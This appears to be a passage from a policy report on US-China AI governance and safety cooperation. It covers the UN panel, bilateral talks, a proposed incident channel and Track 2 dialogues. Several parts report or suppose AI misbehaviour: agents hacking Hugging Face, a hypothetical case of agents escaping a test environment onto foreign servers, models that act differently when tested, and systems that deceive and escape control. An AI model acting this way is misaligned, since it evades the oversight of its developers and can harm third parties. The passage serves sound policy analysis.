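The UN nevertheless chose something close to that, with governments appointing the panel but not approving its text. The fear of dilution has proved only partly right. The panel's report is broad, but its warnings about control and testing are at least as blunt as the Safety Report's. Xinhua, China's state news agency, even reported Bengio's statement that science could not rule out catastrophic harm (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

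The concern about political support looks better founded, because no government has committed itself to any sentence in either report. But line-by-line approval probably would not have worked in 2026. The American government rejected the panel before it had written anything, so it would probably have stayed away or tried to block the text. China could have used the approval process to remove passages on subjects such as state control of information. For now, the scientists' independence has produced two timely and fairly frank reports but left both governments free to ignore them. The next UN report is due in time for a second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

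### The Singapore Consensus

Experts can also agree on what to study without settling how dangerous AI is. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from eleven countries met in Singapore to do this, and in May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It sorts the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

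Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University helped organise the work with Max Tegmark of MIT and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio was involved too. Other participants came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and from American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 2026 version added a direct link to the technical institutes by listing a researcher from CAICT.

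Agreement of this kind is easier to reach because a researcher who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent can both want a reliable way to switch a system off. The document also identifies areas of mutual interest, where even competitors gain by sharing what they learn, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. But a list of research topics doesn't commit anyone to fund the work or publish the results, and it gives governments little guidance on what to do if the research goes badly.

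### The case for a scientific conference

Bommasani wants AI researchers to form a consensus through NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences. He worked on the 2026 Safety Report and considers the series the best available summary of the evidence. But he thinks each report already takes more than a hundred people many months to write and should not also be used to settle what scientists agree on. The AI summits are no substitute because their focus changes with politics. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke there of the "full spectrum of AI risk", and two years later Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety.

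NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and already runs an online system in which researchers review each other's papers. Bommasani proposes that it borrow from the climate panel's working groups. Experts would meet repeatedly, reason towards agreement without voting, use fixed terms for uncertainty, and record dissent. He warns that competing efforts could fragment a consensus, although he accepts that several groups can usefully gather evidence in parallel. Pouget and colleagues were more comfortable with parallel bodies, but they were mainly discussing assessments.

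A conference could help most with disputes about method, such as whether a test measures a model's ability to hack. American and Chinese researchers need common standards for questions like this, and neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel has a procedure for setting them. Industry influence is a difficulty, since AI companies help fund NeurIPS and employ many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this influence.

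It is less clear why governments would listen. Bommasani expects that a process that convinces AI scientists will probably convince policymakers too. One reason to doubt this is that the American government withdrew its support from the Safety Report, which many leading American scientists had helped to write, and gave no public reason.

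## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024–2026

The scientists' reports did not bind Washington or Beijing. The two governments have also discussed AI directly, first under President Biden and then under President Trump. By late November 2026 they had put in writing that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that officials should hold a dialogue on AI with a channel for reporting incidents. They had not said who would staff the channel, and no public account mentions a technical institute attending any of the talks.

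### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Their officials held the only round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society, a technology director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although the ministry also has an arms control department. In their public summaries, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

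Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and easy to make, since neither government was known to be planning otherwise, and it included no means of verifying compliance. In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US government issued no matching statement in the following weeks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say the two leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it.

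By September, AI had become part of the trade negotiations. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for trade with the United States, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on the 20th. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end of its account of the trade talks. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism.

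Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, or training one model on another's output. China called the charge groundless. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for slower development of frontier AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings scaremongering to help America. But in July both governments had also seen what could go wrong, when some 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

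Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel as the visit ended. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies.

### What each government put in writing

| Meeting | American written account | Chinese written account | Said only aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
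| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No matching statement by mid-2026 | An AI dialogue | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting again by November; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again in November; a channel for "AI incidents" | Trump's reluctance to add guardrails |
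| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | Xi's call to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control | Bessent's account of an agreement on military AI |

The September texts are nearly identical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) both include a promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout.

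The difference in names could affect what officials report through the channel. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than people, so an official who took the American term literally might not report a criminal gang's use of an ordinary model to shut down a hospital. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what would be serious enough to report.

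China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi had proposed this during the visit, but it is not on the list of eight deliverables.

After Shenzhen, the American side described more agreement than the Chinese side had published. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human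 control, but it mentions no military agreement and attributes no remark about AI to Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement on guardrails but did not describe them.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima one. It is also much easier to deny, because it rests on one American minister's interview. "Involved" could describe an officer who spends a minute approving a computer-generated list of targets, and each military could decide for itself which operations are "major". In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

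The two governments also want different outcomes from the talks. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang had called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". A Chinese spokesperson, asked by a journalist whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China seems to regard the dialogue as a step towards global rules, while Trump may like it partly because it does not lead to them.

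### A task for the testers

In a speech in New York nine days before Shenzhen, Bessent gave the dialogue a more technical purpose, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

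Sixteen months earlier, the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai had released an action plan with a similar idea. It called for shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, and for a global framework for sharing information about threats. Concordia AI cautioned that the plan came from the conference, not the central government, and named no body to carry it out.

Even so, the two governments may not have the same tests in mind, since China's compulsory tests are mostly about content and America's voluntary ones focus on hacking and weapons. Officials could exchange best practices without realising they meant different tests, but testers from CAICT and the American centre would notice at once.

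There is no public sign that anyone invited the technical institutes to the talks. Published accounts of the New York meeting name He, Bessent and Greer, but no institute. Testers may have briefed the delegations or attended without being named. China's summary of the Geneva meeting listed officials from its industry ministry and the US Commerce Department, which oversee CAICT and NIST respectively, but mentioned neither body. In mid-2026 Asia Society found that American officials, including the centre's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts. It suggested watching for Zeng Yi, the Chinese nominee to the International AI Safety Report, as a sign of how Beijing would approach the new talks.

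Both governments had promised a session of the dialogue for November, but neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who would answer the incident channel

Neither government has named an office to answer messages on the channel. Bessent negotiated it, but the Treasury does not run a watch centre for computer attacks. The national cyber director's office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) deal more directly with such attacks, though Chinese officials might hesitate to describe a weakness in their networks to the NSA, which spies on them. In China the most likely candidates are the foreign ministry, which usually handles contact with foreigners, and the internet regulator with its emergency centre,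 CNCERT/CC.

Earlier communication lines between the two countries often failed because nobody answered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases the equipment worked, but the side that felt wronged did not want to talk yet.

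ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two militaries have separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. If an AI system on a warship misfired, officials would first have to decide whether to use the military line or the AI channel. They could settle this in advance. They could also arrange for whichever office answers to have testers on call, because a duty officer can pass on a message about runaway agents but may not know what to ask next.

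### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society finds the expertise-authority gap, between those who can evaluate frontier models and those who decide policy, in both countries. Governing frontier AI takes five functions, in its account, and neither government has an institution that combines them:

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | The testing centre at NIST; the Energy Department's nuclear security agency | CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other members of CnAISDA |
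| National-security review | National Security Agency, national cyber director, CISA | Ministries of state security and public security, the internet regulator, the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department, White House science office | MIIT, the economic planning commission |
| Diplomacy | State Department, and the Treasury for these talks | Foreign ministry, and He Lifeng's trade team for these talks |
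| Political authorisation | The president and White House staff | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee |

Suppose American testers find that a Chinese open-weight model gives real help with a biological weapon. The centre at NIST can describe the test but cannot decide whether to share it with China. The security agencies may want to classify the result. If they agree to share it, the State Department or the Treasury can deliver it to the Chinese foreign ministry. The ministry lacks the staff to judge the evidence and the rank to instruct the internet regulator or MIIT. CAICT can repeat the test but cannot make the company withdraw the model, so the model can remain available for download even if every office does its job.

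The current negotiators illustrate the problem. Bessent has Trump's confidence, but his staff is small and his department has little history in AI. He Lifeng runs the trade talks, while other members of the leadership oversee most of China's AI policy. Asia Society pays particular attention to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the party commission above the internet regulator. A warning from the regulator's technical staff could reach Xi quickly through Cai, though he may never meet an American negotiator.

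Asia Society expects any useful arrangement to take at least one to two years and to have several layers, in which expert bodies would compare tests under the supervision of security and diplomatic officials. It expects the first agreements to be narrow. It suggests misuse of AI for weapons as an early subject, because neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. This would bring in the Energy Department, which has experience with classified tests. Cyberattacks are also on both governments' lists, but each suspects the other of carrying them out.

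### Is rivalry the simpler explanation?

A sceptic would say that the institutions are missing because the two governments mostly want to beat each other, and that no reorganisation would remove that conflict. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

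Asia Society accepts much of this. It calls mistrust and competition "fundamental" and limits its claim to moments when leaders want to cooperate. It argues that bureaucracy explains why such moments can pass without results. In those cases, it says, an endorsement from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Its main evidence is the Geneva talks, which it says disappeared after the change of president mainly because they were run by generalists without technical institutions behind them.

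The Geneva channel would probably have closed even if it had been full of engineers. The Trump administration reduced American involvement in other work that had plenty of technical staff, including the Network's testing exercises and the climate panel. The timing of the nuclear cases also supports the sceptic's view, since Moscow and Washington arranged to measure each other's explosions within a few years of wanting to.

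The argument is stronger for the period since September 2026. Both leaders have endorsed a dialogue and a channel, so a lack of permission no longer explains why nobody has said who will answer on that channel. Asia Society's explanation will look more plausible if the channel still has no named office in a year and chips and trade have caused no new rupture, while the sceptic's will look more plausible if a dispute over chips ends the talks first.

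James Andrew Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, sees a further obstacle in the two sides' different perceptions of risk and their lack of data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he told a Brookings Institution event in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He preferred to begin with standards and guidelines, which are the ordinary work of NIST and CAICT, so his position is also an argument for sending technical staff.

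### What engineers could exchange

Governments that compete over AI have to ask whether each exchange would make their rival more dangerous. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) wrote that cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by tampering with shared software. Because these risks depend on the subject, they rejected blanket claims that cooperating on AI safety is either harmless or reckless. They concluded that rivals may be able to cooperate suitably on shared protocols and on research into verification, meaning ways to check that someone is keeping a promise about AI.

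A protocol for keeping test logs is an easy case because it specifies only what testers should record and for how long, and a country that adopts it gains no new weapon. A common definition of an incident is similar, as is a rule that testers must report how hard they tried to bring out a model's abilities. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two sides discuss how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that models cannot escape. Knowing how to do this would make a developer in either country safer.

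One simple verification technique uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. A company could register the fingerprint of the model that testers examined. Later, a device that both governments trusted could calculate the fingerprint of the model in use and report only whether the two matched. Without seeing either model, inspectors would learn whether the company had switched them. The device is the weak point, because each side would fear that the other had built it to give false results or steal the weights. Researchers from both countries might therefore usefully design it together.

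Results about dangerous abilities are much riskier to share. If a report describes how a model broke into a certain kind of industrial controller and includes the transcript, readers could use it to repeat the attack. Sharing access to the model is riskier still, because a rival could use its answers to train a competing model. Chinese researchers argue, reasonably, that nobody can assess a model they cannot use. Officials in Washington tend to hear this as a request for American technology, especially after the accusations of distillation.

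The boundary between method and result is not always clear, since methods for testing hacking agents can also help attackers. Bucknall and colleagues judged broad areas of research, so governments would still have to examine each document. The safest starting point may be methods of testing for things neither side wants a model to do for anyone, using models both can already download.

### An incident notice, field by field

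Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" for the incident channel. The two governments would begin with limited information, some of it already public, and add more as they gained experience. An invented case shows what they would have to decide. An American company is testing a group of AI agents, and some of them escape from the test environment and begin running on rented servers in Guangdong. The American government sends this notice:

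| Field | Entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time and number | 3 March, 02:40 GMT, first notice | Almost none |
| Contact | A duty officer, with a technical adviser on call | Neither government has named an office |
| Event | AI agents left a test environment and are running on outside servers | "Loss of control" would be shorter, but the two countries define it differently |
| Scale | 40 servers known, number rising | No common grades of severity |
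| Direction | No person or agency is known to have ordered this | The recipient cannot check it |
| Traces | Network addresses and times of entry | Reveals part of what the sender can observe |
| System | Language-model agents from a private developer | The company may want its name and model kept secret |
| Flaw used | Withheld until repaired; advice on blocking it attached | The recipient needs it for defence and could use it for attack |
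| Action taken | Developer halted its own computers at 02:15 | The sender may not know of every copy |
| Request | Isolate the servers, keep the logs, reply within two hours | The recipient may prefer to study the agents |

The entry on direction is the main reason to have a channel. Chinese network defenders who saw an intrusion from American addresses could not tell whether it was an accident or an attack. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's security studies centre, told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts, classifications and procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thought this required only a recognition of shared weaknesses, not mutual trust.

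The Chinese side could check part of the notice against its own server records. If the addresses and times matched, it would have some reason to believe the rest. It still could not confirm that nobody had ordered the intrusion, since a real attacker might send a false apology as cover. Several years of accurate notices would make the next one more credible. An accident that stays inside a laboratory leaves no records abroad to check, so the channel will probably work best for incidents that cross a border.

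The request might lead an American official not to send the notice. If the agents had copied their model's weights to Guangdong, sending the notice would reveal to a rival government where to find one of the most valuable secrets in the American economy. The official would have to weigh that loss against the risk that China would mistake the intrusion for an attack. Companies face a similar choice one step earlier, because the government can report only what a developer tells it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the absence of private companies was a gap in the plan.

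The two governments could practice using the channel before they need it. Each could write the notice it would have wanted about the Hugging Face attack, which is already public, and they could compare the two. The differences would reveal more about what each government considers an incident than another joint statement could.

### The unofficial meetings

Track 2 dialogues have already produced much of the experience that such a rehearsal would need. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, led by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada, began in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024 on red lines, the scientists opposed any AI system that copied or improved itself without human approval, sought power, or helped to build weapons of mass destruction. At the third, in Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare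 together for AI emergencies.

The fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Its statement, often called the Shanghai Consensus, warned that advanced systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". The signatories asked developers to provide safety assurances, governments to commit to verifiable red lines, and funders to invest in AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, while this one said that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and tended to do so.

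These meetings have more clearly supplied people than wording. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, all prominent in CnAISDA, signed in Shanghai, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American Center for AI Safety. Asia Society calls the Chinese members of this group the likeliest source of expertise for a government channel, though none of them has authority to negotiate. But the leaders' phrase about keeping AI under human control was in Chinese policy before the dialogues began.

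The incident channel has a closer parallel in Track 2 discussions. During the same week in Shanghai, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, and centres at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. One of the hosts was the centre where Sun works. Fourteen months later, Bessent proposed a notification system. No published evidence connects his proposal to the workshop, and an American official could have taken the idea from the Cold War hotline. But some people in both countries have already discussed how such a system might work, because of the workshop.

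The Chinese participants now have more direct access to their government than the Americans have to theirs, the reverse of the 1960s. Several of the Chinese participants advise their government or have served in it. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The American signatories are mostly academics and heads of private organisations, and the administration that would have to act on their advice has shown little interest in it.
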